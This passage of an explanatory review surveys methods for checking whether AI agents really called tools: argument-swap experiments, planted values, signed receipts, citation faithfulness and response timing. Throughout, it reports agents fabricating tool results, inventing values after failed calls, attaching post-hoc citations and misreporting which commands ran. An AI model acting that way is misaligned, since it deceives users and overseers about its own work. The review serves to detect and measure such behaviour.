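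Its figures were still correct, so they all passed the accuracy check. They may have come from training data or from the prompt, which a later code review found had been leaking the graded answers. Ye and Lin discovered the failure only when a person read the log. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that a tool ran, unless the model had no other way to get it. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes a testing tool that sets the score for an agent's text to zero if the log shows that the agent answered without invoking any tool.

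### Replacing London with Manchester

In the multiplication example, an operator altered the calculator's result to test whether the answer depended on it. Gurram's experiment altered the request instead. After the agent wrote its first tool call, the harness replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, for example by changing London to Manchester or moving a date by 180 days. The harness then executed the altered call and returned the result, so the agent could discover the change only by noticing that the result looked wrong.

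Gurram compared each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model, which gave 1,085 pairs from seven models. The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, or 22.0 percentage points after rounding (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). Only the altered run was wrong in 286 pairs, and only the unaltered run in 47. Many runs never executed the altered call successfully, which makes the measured effect smaller. In the 376 pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and no call failed validation, the error rate rose by 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%.

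Scores based on the text barely reflected this increase in errors. A panel of three judge models measured a rise of 2.5 points, while word matching measured a fall of 3.2 points, because an answer about the wrong city can still contain words from the reference.

If a model had answered from memory, replacing London with Manchester should have made no difference to the answer. The 22.0-point increase is therefore good evidence that many answers depended on the tool, but it doesn't measure how many. The validator marks a run as wrong if the altered argument was never corrected, whatever the answer contains. That was the reason for failure in 157 of the 286 pairs that went from right to wrong. In 135 of those, the answer also contained values that the correct tool result didn't support. The other 22 passed the check on their values, so they count as errors without showing dependence. A test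 for dependence should compare only the answers.

A single pair of runs is also weak evidence of whether a particular answer depended on a tool. Gurram found that two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini received different labels on about 15% of tasks, even with the sampling temperature at zero, which is meant to minimise random variation. An operator checking one answer should repeat both the altered and the unaltered run several times.

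An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The alteration raised Gemini-2.0-Flash's error rate by only 0.6 points, but this is little evidence of resistance to bad data, because the model executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs. Even when the altered call does run, the agent may find the right value through another call. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,191 runs with false information planted in tool results, and emphasises that the agent's own choices determine whether it sees contrary evidence. In 44 runs the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it also appeared, but the evidence came before the agent first used the affected fact in only 17 of them. An agent that sees such evidence in time and gives the right answer has still depended on a tool, though not on the one that was altered.

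Experiments that alter tool results avoid some of these complications. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) disturbed four parts of the tool-calling process in seven models, including the user's request and the tool descriptions. Changes to the tools' output did the most damage, which is consistent with agents largely accepting what a tool returns.

### One author, one harness and a pilot with real tools

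Gurram worked alone, wrote the validator's rules while inspecting some of the data they would score, and used a single adjudicator for disputes with the annotators. The harness also lowered the models' accuracy by omitting descriptions of the tools' arguments. When Gurram added them, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on unaltered runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The models range from GPT-3.5-Turbo to Gemini-2.5-Flash, so none is newer than 2025.

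Models might fabricate more with simulated tools if they take them less seriously, but a pilot with real tools is somewhat reassuring. Four OpenAI models each attempted 80 tasks with simulated tools and again with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. They gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones. Gurram decided in advance to treat differences within 10 points as equivalent, which is a generous margin for rates this low. The difference was larger for GPT-4.1, which fabricated 8.8 points less often with real tools. The pilot also used different tasks from the main study, so it can't confirm the rates in the table.

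Gurram has withdrawn several claims from earlier versions of the study, which relied on the descriptive references. One of those versions circulated as *Judge Reliability, Propagation Cascades, and Runtime Mitigation in AgentProp-Bench* (2026). In the earlier analysis, Gemini-2.0-Flash appeared to reject 95% of the altered arguments, but it was mostly not calling tools. Gurram had also claimed that a monitor reduced hallucination in every model that called tools by withholding answers after repeated tool errors or when they contained a number found in no tool result. When he rescored one model with the validator, the monitor did no better than withholding answers at random. These corrections make the current version more credible but also show how much the conclusions depended on the scoring method. Nobody has yet reported an independent replication.

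### Newer models

No study has repeated Gurram's measurement on the leading models of 2026. The closest study, *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), gave nineteen models 750 questions that required a tool, in fields such as finance and medicine. Its harness used native function calling, so it did not have the fault in Gurram's harness, but the models still executed no valid tool call on 11.8% to 28.5% of the questions. The rate was 11.8% for Grok-4.3, 14.2% for GPT-5.4-Mini and 19.9% for Qwen3.6-27B.

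These figures include refusals and calls that the model wrote incorrectly, so they are only upper limits on fabrication. On these questions, Grok-4.3 invented a tool result without calling a tool in at most 11.8% of cases, and possibly far fewer. In Ye and Lin's later tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.6-27B, after they had removed the faulty template, their detector found no skipped tools in 207 accurate extractions. However, the task was narrow and strongly favored opening the datasheet.

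Two smaller models that Soni left out of the main ranking, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, executed no tool calls cleanly on these questions, yet some of their answers began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible values. The harness may have failed to recognise mistral-7b's calls. Both models may also have copied the wording from the instructions, which included a sample answer that began the same way. A model can cite a tool because it is following a template, and this could also happen in commercial services that ask for citations in a fixed format.

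For the largest recent models, there are acknowledgements of fabrication but no rates. R&D World quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 as reporting instances of "fabricating research results", which does not necessarily involve a missing tool call.

Even a complete list of executed calls would miss some invented results. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Gemini-2.5-Flash to call a tool that returned nothing usable. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model gave an unsupported value or a false reason for not answering. The rate was 45.3% when the tool reported success but had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", and zero when the tool reported an error. All these runs would pass a check that a tool had been called, so the log has to include what the tool returned. An outsider who receives a log from the harness operator also has to trust that it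 is genuine, unless the harness signs a receipt for each call.

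## Planted values and signed receipts as proof that a tool ran

An outsider who can't get a trustworthy log can still test for tool use with a planted value, which is a random value that only a tool call can reach. Suppose an operator adds an order from an invented customer, Brindle & Co., to a company's database, gives it the random six-digit reference number 482913, and asks the company's agent for that number. If the reply contains 482913, the number almost certainly came from the database, because it exists nowhere else.

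DataRobot's *Tool Grounding*, the documentation for a component that tests agents, describes a simple check using planted values. The component receives the agent's final reply but not its tool calls. It searches the reply for the planted values and returns 1 if all of them are there and 0 if any is missing. The documentation calls a value that appears "un-fakeable proof" that the agent used its data source. That is nearly right if a query is the only way to reach the value.

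### The odds of a lucky guess

A six-digit value can be anything from 000000 to 999999, so a single guess has one chance in 1,000,000 of being right. This holds however the model guesses, as long as a random number generator chose the value. A person might choose a predictable value such as 123456, which a model might also guess. A reply that listed ten different numbers would have ten chances in a million. Over 1,000 tests with a fresh value and one guess each time, the probability of at least one lucky guess is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1000, or about 0.1%.

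If the agent reports the value in 90% of runs where it queries the database, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.000001, or 900,000. An observer who had put the probability of a tool call at one in a thousand should raise it to about 99.9%. By comparison, GPT-4.1-mini's reported tool results had a likelihood ratio of about 1.07 in Gurram's harness.

In practice, a leak is a much bigger worry than a guess. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the value reached the model some other way lowers the ratio from 900,000 to about 900. The harness may have saved the value from an earlier test, or it may search the database as soon as a question arrives and paste the record into the prompt. Ye and Lin's prompt, for example, had been leaking the graded answers. An operator can check for leaks by asking the same question with the tool switched off, when the value should never appear.

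### When the value is missing

A missing value is much weaker evidence. With the same 90% reporting rate, the value is missing in 10% of runs with a query and in nearly all runs without one, so its absence favours "no tool" by about 10 to 1. If the agent reports the value only half the time, the ratio is 2 to 1.

DataRobot's documentation lists guessing, refusing and skipping the tool as reasons for a score of 0, but an agent that calls the tool can also score 0. It may search for the wrong customer, receive an error, or find the record but leave the number out of its summary. In the forced-call experiment with Gemini-2.5-Flash, a tool ran every time but returned nothing usable, so every run would have failed a planted-value test. Formatting can also cause a failure, because DataRobot's code ignores capitalization but otherwise looks for the exact string. A reply that gives the number as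 "482,913", with a comma, scores 0. The same code would find a short planted value such as 42 inside 1,429, which is another reason to use long values.

The test also covers only questions about planted data. It can show that an agent queried the database for the Brindle order, but not for yesterday's sales figures. And most users can't add records to a company's database. They can publish a random number on their own web page and ask a service to read it. This tests whether the service's browsing tool works, but gives little information about its other answers.

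### News, prices and hashes

Some ordinary questions work a little like planted values because their answers are hard to get without a tool, but the two differ in what else could produce the answer.

| What the observer asks for | Chance of a lucky guess | Could long hidden reasoning produce it? | Could inserted context produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted six-digit value | 1 in 1,000,000 | No | Yes, if the harness pastes in the record |
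| A fact from after the training cutoff | Often high: about 1 in 2 for the winner of a final | Not reliably, but it can improve the guess | Yes, from news or search results |
| A live share price, to the cent | Perhaps 1 in 600 | Not reliably, but it can narrow the range | Yes, from a price feed |
| The MD5 hash of a new string | 1 in 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38 | Yes, in principle | Only if software has already computed it |
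| A hash from an unpublished algorithm | Negligible for a long hash | No, unless the prompt describes the algorithm | Only if software has already computed it |

The figure for the share price assumes the model can estimate the price to within three dollars either way without a lookup, which leaves 601 possible prices. An observer would also have to allow for the price moving between the lookup and the reply. Recent facts are the weakest of these tests, partly because many have only a few possible answers and services have good reasons to put today's news into the prompt.

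The hash is the most interesting case because a new string's hash is hard to guess and unlikely to be in the prompt, but anyone who knows the algorithm can work it out. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes hashing in the When2Tool benchmark and states that a model can't compute hashes for new inputs. The easy hashing tasks use strings such as "hello", whose MD5 hash a model may have memorised, and the hard ones use custom algorithms with unusual constants.

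The claim seems too strong for a standard algorithm. MD5 processes a short string in 64 steps of arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. Some models have used up to 30,000 hidden tokens on a single calculation, which would allow more than 450 tokens per step. But each step must be accurate, because one wrong bit normally spoils the result. A model that got each step right 99% of the time would finish correctly in about 53% of attempts, and one with 95% accuracy per step in about 4%. An observer can make the test harder by using a longer string. For 640 ordinary characters, MD5 takes 704 steps, and a model with 99% accuracy per step would succeed less than 0.1% of the time.

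An agent that returns a planted value cannot have worked it out by reasoning, but the value may have been inserted into its context. If the agent returns the correct hash of a long new string, the main alternative to a tool is a very large amount of reasoning. An observer can combine the two tests by asking the agent to fetch a planted value and return its hash.

### Tasks that need a tool

Experiments on when models call tools give little support to inferring tool use from a task's difficulty alone. A model that can't reliably multiply two seven-digit numbers may still not use a calculator when given one.

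*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests models on 3,652 questions that call for live information, a database or a specialised tool, so any direct answer would be invented. For each question, it measures which of four prewritten responses a model assigns the highest probability: a direct answer, a tool call, a request for more information, or an admission that it can't answer. In 1,295 of the questions, the right tool was available and the user had supplied everything it required, but xLAM 7B, a model trained for tool use, still rated the invented answer most probable in 133 of them. In another 1,295, none of the available tools could answer the question, but Llama 3.1 70B rated a tool call most probable in 1,030. These models are older and were scored on prewritten responses, so the rates may not hold for what current models write.

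When2Call leaves out the questions that matter most to an observer, those a model might answer with or without a tool. When2Tool includes them among its 2,700 test tasks, which cover arithmetic, factual lookup, code tracing and similar fields at three levels of difficulty. Without tools, the six models that Sun and colleagues tested solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks and 15.5% of the hard ones.

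With tools available, the models often called them for tasks they could have done alone. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. On 450 tasks that each had three linked steps, it made only 985 calls and got 62.4% right. The researchers then tried starting its replies with a sentence that steered it towards or away from a tool, depending on a prediction from its internal activity. Its calls rose to 1,789 and its accuracy to 80.3%, so it had evidently been missing calls that would have helped. In another condition, when told to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, the model wrote that it would call tools but made no valid call in 2,250 tasks. It still got 47.9% of them right.

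The 15.5% figure also limits how strongly a correct answer to a hard task indicates tool use. Even if an agent with a tool solved every hard task, a correct answer would be only about 6.5 times more likely with a tool than without one. The figure is an average over very different tasks. One asks whether 104,729 is prime, which a model can get right half the time by guessing, while others ask about invented organisations that no model could have learned about in training.

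Difficulty also depends on the model, so Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured it separately for each of four small models in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They gave each model every problem ten times without tools and counted a tool as necessary for a problem if the model failed it at least once. They then offered a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and recorded whether the model called it.

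| Model | Called the calculator when necessary | Called the calculator when unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 438 of 578 (76%) | 1,526 of 3,422 (45%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 253 of 834 (30%) | 481 of 3,166 (15%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 419 of 1,623 (26%) | 335 of 2,377 (14%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 526 of 2,085 (25%) | 600 of 1,915 (31%) |

For the first three models, need is weak evidence of use, since a call was roughly twice as likely when the calculator was necessary. For Llama-3.2-3B, learning that the model could not reliably solve a problem alone should make an observer slightly less confident that it used the calculator. The definition of need is strict, since a model that succeeds nine times out of ten still counts as needing a tool. But the pattern also appeared on 817 factual questions with a search tool, where between 30.8% and 41.8% of the models' decisions did not match their needs.

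Both teams found that a simple classifier could often predict from a model's internal activity, before the model wrote anything, whether it needed a tool. The models' decisions to call a tool reflected that information poorly. An outside observer can't read the internal activity, so they need evidence of the call itself.

### A NABAOS receipt, field by field

The harness can supply that evidence. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NABAOS, a system in which the harness creates a receipt whenever it executes a tool call. In Basu's example, an agent searches a user's email for messages from Alice.

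| Field | Content in the example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| id | A unique identifier | Lets the answer refer to this particular call |
| tool_name | email_search | Identifies the tool |
| input_hash | SHA-256 hash of the search parameters | Lets a checker confirm what the agent asked for |
| output_hash | SHA-256 hash of the raw result | Lets a checker confirm what the tool returned |
| result_count | 3 | Exposes a wrong count in the answer |
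| facts | Sender "Alice", subject "Deadline update" | Exposes wrong details in the answer |
| timestamp_ms | 1708300000000, a moment on 18 February 2024 | Dates the call |
| duration_ms | 150 | Gives the running time in milliseconds |
| signature | A code computed with a secret key | Shows that the harness issued the receipt |

SHA-256 is a hash algorithm, like MD5. The hashes let someone who has the original parameters and result confirm that they are the right ones, but they don't reveal either. The signature is an HMAC, which combines a message with a secret key:

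signature = HMAC-SHA256(id | tool_name | input_hash | output_hash | timestamp_ms, secret key)

The model never receives the key. It can invent an identifier or write a whole receipt that looks genuine, but it can't produce a matching signature.

The formula leaves out the result count, the facts and the duration. Someone could therefore edit the count in a stored receipt from 3 to 5 and the signature would still match, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate it. The signature does cover the hash of the raw result, so a checker who has kept that result can still recount the emails. Adding the missing fields to the formula would be an easy fix.

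A more basic limit is that checking an HMAC requires the same key as creating one. The harness operator can check the receipts, but a customer without the key can't, and a customer with the key could forge them. The receipts therefore help the operator catch tool use that its own model made up, but they give an outsider who doubts the operator little more than an unsigned log would. With a public-key signature, anyone can check a receipt, but only the holder of the private key can create one. That would stop other people from forging the operator's receipts, but the operator could still sign a receipt for a call that never ran.

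### From receipt to verdict

When the user asks about Alice's messages, the harness runs the search, then signs and stores the receipt. It gives the model the raw result, the receipt's identifier and an instruction to label each factual claim in its reply by where it comes from. The labels follow the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified the sources of knowledge. A claim may report a tool's output directly, draw an inference or comparison from it, cite an outside source, state that something was absent, or have no supporting evidence.

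A program then checks each claim according to its label. For "Alice sent you 3 emails", it looks up the receipt, recomputes the signature, and compares the number and the sender with the stored fields. For "Alice seems worried about the deadline", which is an inference, it checks only that the emails behind it exist. "You have no messages from Alice" passes only if the search returned nothing, and a claim that cites a news site passes only if the agent fetched a page from it. The user receives the reply with one of five ratings, from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded". The whole check takes less than 15 milliseconds.

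The model has to supply the labels itself. Claude models did so in about 92% of replies and open-weight models in about 85%. The system treats an unlabelled reply as having no evidence. A model could also label an inference as tool output, but the checks for invented identifiers, wrong counts and false claims of absence don't rely on accurate labels.

### 1,800 scenarios with injected errors

Basu tested NABAOS on 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were clean and 1,200 contained an error that the benchmark's software had inserted into an otherwise correct reply. There were 200 cases of each of six error types. NABAOS detected 94.2% of fabricated tool references, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and 78.4% of invented web sources. It wrongly flagged 4% of the clean replies. A classifier that used features of the reply detected 65% of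 the fabricated tool references, and asking the model twice and comparing the replies detected 38%.

The 94.2% is lower than it should be. The benchmark fabricates a reference by inserting an identifier that matches no receipt, so looking up the identifier should catch every one. Basu describes this check as deterministic but doesn't explain why it missed 5.8%. The overall detection rate, which Basu gives as 91%, is a smaller puzzle. With equal numbers of each type of error, it should be the plain average of the six rates, which is 87.2%.

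The larger problem is that the injected errors closely match the checks. A false identifier is easy to catch because the checker looks up identifiers. Gurram's agents fabricated tool use by stating a temperature, and o3 did it by telling a story about a laptop, but neither cited a receipt. NABAOS would probably rate such claims as ungrounded, which warns the user but puts an invented tool result in the same category as an ordinary statement from memory. In the benchmark, 71.2% of ungrounded claims were correct, so users might reasonably learn to ignore the warning. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler and calls the benchmark a necessary first step. A better test would run NABAOS on agents that fabricate tool use unprompted, such as those in Gurram's logs, and count how many fabrications it catches.

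Receipts also exist only for calls that the harness executes. If a company uses an outside agent that browses the web on its own, the company's harness has nothing to sign. Basu's fallback is to fetch the cited pages again and repeat any calculations. This can reveal that a page doesn't exist, but finding the page doesn't show that the agent read it.

### Binding a claim to the run that produced it

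Genuine records can still mislead if someone combines them wrongly. Suppose an agent checks the price of a part on a supplier's website and finds €4.10 on Monday and €4.60 on Tuesday. Tuesday's report gives the price as €4.10 and cites Monday's page. The page did show that price, and the log of Tuesday's visit is complete, so a checker who examined the citation and the log separately would find nothing wrong with either.

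Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, prevent this by tying the pieces together. Their receipt records exactly where the claim appears in the agent's output, down to the first and last character. It also identifies the supporting passage, the version of the source, and the ordered sequence of events that led to the answer. A single hash covers all of these:

joint digest = SHA-256(fixed label, execution digest, claim hash, claim position, evidence hash, manifest hash)

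The execution digest is a hash of every recorded event up to the answer, and the manifest identifies the run and its collection of sources. To check a receipt, a program extracts the claim from the recorded output, rereads the cited passage, and recomputes the digests. If someone has moved the claim to another answer or replaced the cited page with a version from another day, the results no longer match the receipt.

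The researchers made 1,280 such substitutions, and the system detected 1,275. It detected 99.2% of the claims moved from one answer to another. A citation with a separate log detected 18.0% of these, and only 22.7% when both had the same run number. When the researchers removed one of the system's checks, it detected only 1.6% to 6.3% of the corresponding substitutions, so each check caught substitutions that the others mostly missed. Like Basu's errors, these substitutions were artificial, and nobody knows how often real agents or their operators mix up records this way.

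A valid receipt doesn't mean that the source supports the claim. In one test on 128 questions, the agent answered with the title of the top-ranked document. Every receipt was valid, but only 7.8% of the answers were right by a rough title-matching measure. In another test, the researchers wrote 16 claims that a passage didn't support but that shared enough words with it to pass a simple overlap test. The system accepted all 16. Hu and colleagues therefore report support separately from integrity. Their best checker for support still accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims, and 9.4% when the claims failed in ways that were new to it.

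The method also assumes an honest recorder. The digests contain no secret key, so anyone who can rewrite the entire record can recompute them without detection, unless an auditor already holds a copy of the originals. A digest also cannot correct an event that was logged wrongly. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that roughly 7% of the agent transcripts it examined contained small-scale misreporting of which commands had run.

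### Citing a source the answer didn't use

Even with an honest recorder and a source that supports the claim, a receipt proves only that a call ran and what it returned. An agent that looks up the capital of France will pass every check in NABAOS, though it would almost certainly have answered "Paris" without the lookup. Such calls are common. On 1,526 problems in the calculator experiment, Qwen3-8B made calls that could have had genuine receipts, though it had solved those problems ten times out of ten without help.

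*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations, where the document supports the statement, from faithful ones, where the answer causally depended on the document. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents to answer from.) If a model already knows an answer and then attaches a document that agrees with it, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and the paper calls it post-rationalized. A document that merely mentions the answer makes the citation incorrect as well. A careful reader can catch an incorrect citation by opening the document, but can't distinguish a correct, post-rationalized one from a citation to a source the model used.

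Adding citations after the fact seems to be fairly common. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They compared an instruction-trained model with three search agents trained from it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The agents added citations after the fact about as often as the original model, and one did so slightly more often. This is expected if the reward depends only on the answer, since a correct answer gets the same reward whether it came from memory or the document.

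Altering a call's result, as in the test with the false product, can show whether an answer relied on it. A planted value can show this without alteration, because the model could not already know the value. If the receipt shows that the order database returned 482913 and the reply contains 482913, the operator knows that the call ran and that its result reached the answer.

Receipts are less useful for confirming that an answer was direct. If the harness signs every call, the absence of a receipt shows only that no tool ran through that harness. Tools on the provider's servers, hidden reasoning and discarded drafts would leave no receipt.

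## What the delay before an answer reveals

Hidden reasoning leaves no record that the user can see, but it delays the answer, and anyone who sends a request can time that delay. The useful measurement is the first-token delay, the wait for the first visible piece of the answer. API customers can measure it precisely by streaming the reply, which delivers the text as the model writes it.

### Where the seconds go

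The delay is a sum of several parts:

first-token delay = network time + queue time + prompt processing + (hidden tokens × time per token) + tool time

Network time is how long the request and the first piece of the reply take to travel, usually a fraction of a second. Queue time is the wait for a free place on the provider's hardware. It depends on other customers' use, so it can change from minute to minute even for the same question.

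Prompt processing is the work a model does on the prompt before it can generate anything. Engineers call this stage prefill and the generation that follows decode. The model processes the prompt's tokens together, which is much faster per token than generating them, but long prompts still take a while. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, approximate the time for long prompts as

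T ≈ β × L × ℓ² × d + α

L is the model's number of layers, ℓ is the length of the prompt in tokens, and d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token internally. The constants β and α come from fitting the formula to measurements. Doubling the length of a long prompt roughly quadruples the first term, so if a harness pastes documents into the prompt without showing the user, the user may wait longer even though the model neither reasoned nor called a tool.

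The model generates hidden tokens one after another, so the delay they add grows in proportion to their number. Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, note that generation often accounts for most of the delay when a model reasons at length in writing. A draft that the service withholds adds to the delay in the same way.

Tool time is how long the tool takes to run. A tool call also lengthens the other parts of the delay, because the model has to write the request and the harness then calls the model again with a longer prompt.

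The sum covers only what happens before the first visible piece. If an agent writes "I'll look that up" and then searches, the first-token delay is short and the search appears as a pause in the middle of the reply. Recording when every piece arrives makes such pauses visible.

### GPT-5 at four effort settings

*Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals for Multiple Choice Type* (Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn, 2026) reports first-token delays from a study of how OpenAI's models respond to contradiction. The researchers streamed answers to two physics questions from seventeen model configurations. One question asked how fast a basketball is moving at the bottom of a ramp, and the other required reading a diagram of a ball whose string breaks. Each configuration answered each question 40 times from scratch. In further runs, the researchers inserted an invented earlier answer,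 followed by a user's objection and a different answer.

GPT-5 has a setting for reasoning effort with four levels, while GPT-4.1 does no hidden reasoning. The table gives median first-token delays in seconds.

| Question and turn | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, low | GPT-5, medium | GPT-5, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, first answer | 0.4 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.4 | 22.3 |
| Ramp, after objection | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5.8 | 16.4 | 36.5 |
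| Diagram, first answer | 1.0 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 21.3 | 37.4 |
| Diagram, after objection | 0.9 | 1.4 | 10.8 | 28.4 | 52.6 |

GPT-5's median delays at minimal effort are well below those at its other settings. Above minimal, the delay is a poor guide to the setting unless the observer also knows the question. GPT-5 took 10.0 seconds at low effort on the diagram, slightly longer than at medium effort on the ramp, and it took almost as long at medium effort on the diagram as at high effort on the ramp. The older reasoning model o3 varied even more, from 7.2 seconds on the ramp to 47.9 on the diagram, both after an objection. The delay also depends on the model. GPT-5-nano, a smaller version, took only 1.3 seconds at low effort on the diagram after an objection, less than GPT-5 took at minimal effort.

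The minimal setting also helps explain why the delays vary. At high effort, GPT-5 took 15.1 seconds longer to begin its first answer on the diagram than on the ramp, and an objection to the ramp answer added 14.2 seconds. At minimal effort, the diagram added only 0.9 seconds and the objection added nothing. Processing a picture or a longer conversation evidently takes little time, so most of the increase at high effort probably came from more hidden reasoning.

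Dunlap and colleagues report only medians, which don't show how often GPT-5 at minimal effort takes ten seconds to begin. To calculate a likelihood ratio, an observer needs reference runs of the same question. Suppose 40 runs with reasoning switched off all begin within 5 seconds. The true share of slower runs could still be as high as about 7% (the upper end of a 95% confidence bound). If half of the runs at high effort take at least 22 seconds, then a wait that long favours high effort over no reasoning by at least 0.5 ÷ 0.072, or about 7 to 1. With 400 reference runs, all under 5 seconds, the ratio would be at least 67 to 1. Both ratios compare only these two settings and can't show whether the model used a tool.

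### 2,140 hidden tokens, or a slow search

On the ramp question, GPT-5 took 21.4 seconds longer at high effort than at minimal effort. If it generates 100 tokens a second, that is enough time for about 2,140 hidden tokens. Dunlap and colleagues mention no tools, so hidden reasoning is the natural explanation for the delay.

Someone who meets the same wait in a commercial service has less to go on. A search that takes 15 seconds leaves 6.4 seconds, or about 640 hidden tokens, and produces exactly the same delay. So does any other combination that satisfies

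hidden tokens = 100 × (21.4 − tool time in seconds)

The estimate also depends on the assumed speed. The delay fits 1,070 hidden tokens at 50 tokens a second and 4,280 at 200. An observer can estimate the speed from the visible text. For example, a 300-token answer that takes 3 seconds to appear suggests 100 tokens a second. This works only if the model writes its hidden text at the same speed. The calculation also assumes that the service runs one attempt at a time. A service that runs five in parallel could use five times as many tokens in the same time.

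The easiest way to tell the two explanations apart is to check the provider's hidden token count, which should be near 2,140 if the model only reasoned and near 640 if it also searched. Observers without a count they trust can change the model's settings and measure the delay again. Setting reasoning effort to minimal should remove most of the 21.4 seconds if the model only reasoned, but only about 6 seconds if a search took the rest. Turning off the search tool should remove little of the delay in the first case and most of it in the second. Both tests are imperfect, because a model that reasons less may search more, and one that can't search may reason for longer.

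An observer can run a cleaner test by controlling how fast the tool responds. The observer asks a service to read a page on the observer's own website, which is set to either send the page immediately or hold it for 10 seconds, at random. If replies begin about 10 seconds later on average when the page is held, the service waited for the page before answering. The site's log would show only that the service visited. Hidden reasoning can't explain the difference, because the model has no access to the random choice. Like planting a value, this test works only with data the observer controls.

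For arithmetic, the observer can vary the size of the problem. Long multiplication requires 9 single-digit products for two three-digit numbers and 49 for two seven-digit numbers. If a model writes out those steps where the observer can't see them, the delay should grow as the numbers get longer. A calculator takes almost no time for either problem, so the delay should stay nearly flat, but it would also be flat if the model answered directly. A calculator call might add less than a second, mostly for writing the request and processing the prompt again, and a slightly slow network can add as much, so timing is much better at detecting slow tools than fast ones. Someone who can watch the network may see separate bursts of packets when an agent calls a tool from a local machine.

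### Busy servers, caches and held-back text

All these calculations assume that the service itself behaves the same way from one request to the next. It often doesn't.

Heavy load lengthens the queue and can also slow generation. Providers save money by batching, or processing many customers' requests together, and a larger batch usually slows each customer's tokens. If the speed falls from 100 tokens a second to 60, then 2,140 hidden tokens take 35.7 seconds, and an observer who still assumes 100 tokens a second would infer about 3,570 hidden tokens. Observers usually correct for this by sending the request of interest and a reference request in random order over several hours, so that busy periods affect both.

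Caching can shorten the delay. A server can store its work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it for later prompts that begin the same way. Pei and colleagues point out that the cost of a fixed opening therefore depends on the provider's infrastructure. An observer who asks the same question twice may get a faster second reply even though the model generated just as many hidden tokens. Starting each prompt with a new random string prevents most of this reuse. It usually also stops the service from returning a stored reply, which would arrive almost immediately however long the original took.

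Speculative decoding generates predictable text faster than surprising text. A small, fast model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass and keeps those it accepts. Routine algebra in the hidden reasoning might be generated twice as fast as the visible explanation, or the visible text might be more predictable and therefore faster. The speed of the visible answer is therefore only a rough guide to the speed of the hidden text.

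Buffering can make a direct answer look as if the model had reasoned first. A service may hold text until it has a complete sentence, or until a safety filter has checked the whole reply. GPT-4.1's median answer to the ramp question was 1,432 characters long, or perhaps 360 tokens. When streamed, it began after 0.4 seconds. If the service had held it until the end, at 100 tokens a second, the user would have waited about 4 seconds and could have mistaken the extra delay for the time taken to generate 360 hidden reasoning tokens. But the whole answer would have appeared at once, which would reveal the buffering.

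A provider can also add a fixed or random delay to stop customers from learning anything from the timing. Ellis and colleagues used response times to estimate the number of layers and the total size of open models. They concluded that restricting other data from the API will not hide these properties unless providers also protect the timing.

Load, buffering and deliberate pauses all lengthen the wait, so a short delay is better evidence than a long one. At 100 tokens a second, a model that starts its reply after 0.9 seconds can have generated at most 90 hidden tokens in sequence, even if the network and processing the prompt took no time. That is strong evidence against thousands of tokens of reasoning after the request arrived. It doesn't rule out the use of a calculator, a stored reply or several short attempts in parallel, and the limit of 90 is only as accurate as the assumed speed.

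Calibration on other models doesn't solve these problems. Ellis and colleagues timed open models on their own servers, using long prompts and very short outputs so that prompt processing took most of the time. Even with the correct value of d, their estimates of depth and total size were off by about 50% on average for models with at least three billion parameters. Estimates for smaller models were worse, and the Qwen3.5 family needed a different β from the rest. The researchers have not tested the method across varied serving environments. Estimating hidden tokens from outside is a somewhat different problem, but an outsider has even less control over the server.

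### Fewer tokens, but a longer wait

When a model uses tools, its response time can stop tracking its token count. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both in *AlphaDiana*, where Qwen3.5-27B attempted each of the thirty problems of AIME 26, a mathematics competition, four times. In the baseline condition, called Direct, the model gave a single response without tools, but that response could include long reasoning, so it was not necessarily a direct answer. In another condition, the model worked through OpenCode, a harness that lets it run commands, search files and retrieve web pages.

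With OpenCode, the model generated 24.6% fewer output tokens than in the Direct condition but took 49.6% longer. Each output token therefore took about twice as long on average (1.496 ÷ 0.754 = 1.98). An observer who applied the model's speed in the Direct condition to OpenCode would have inferred 49.6% more tokens when there were 24.6% fewer.

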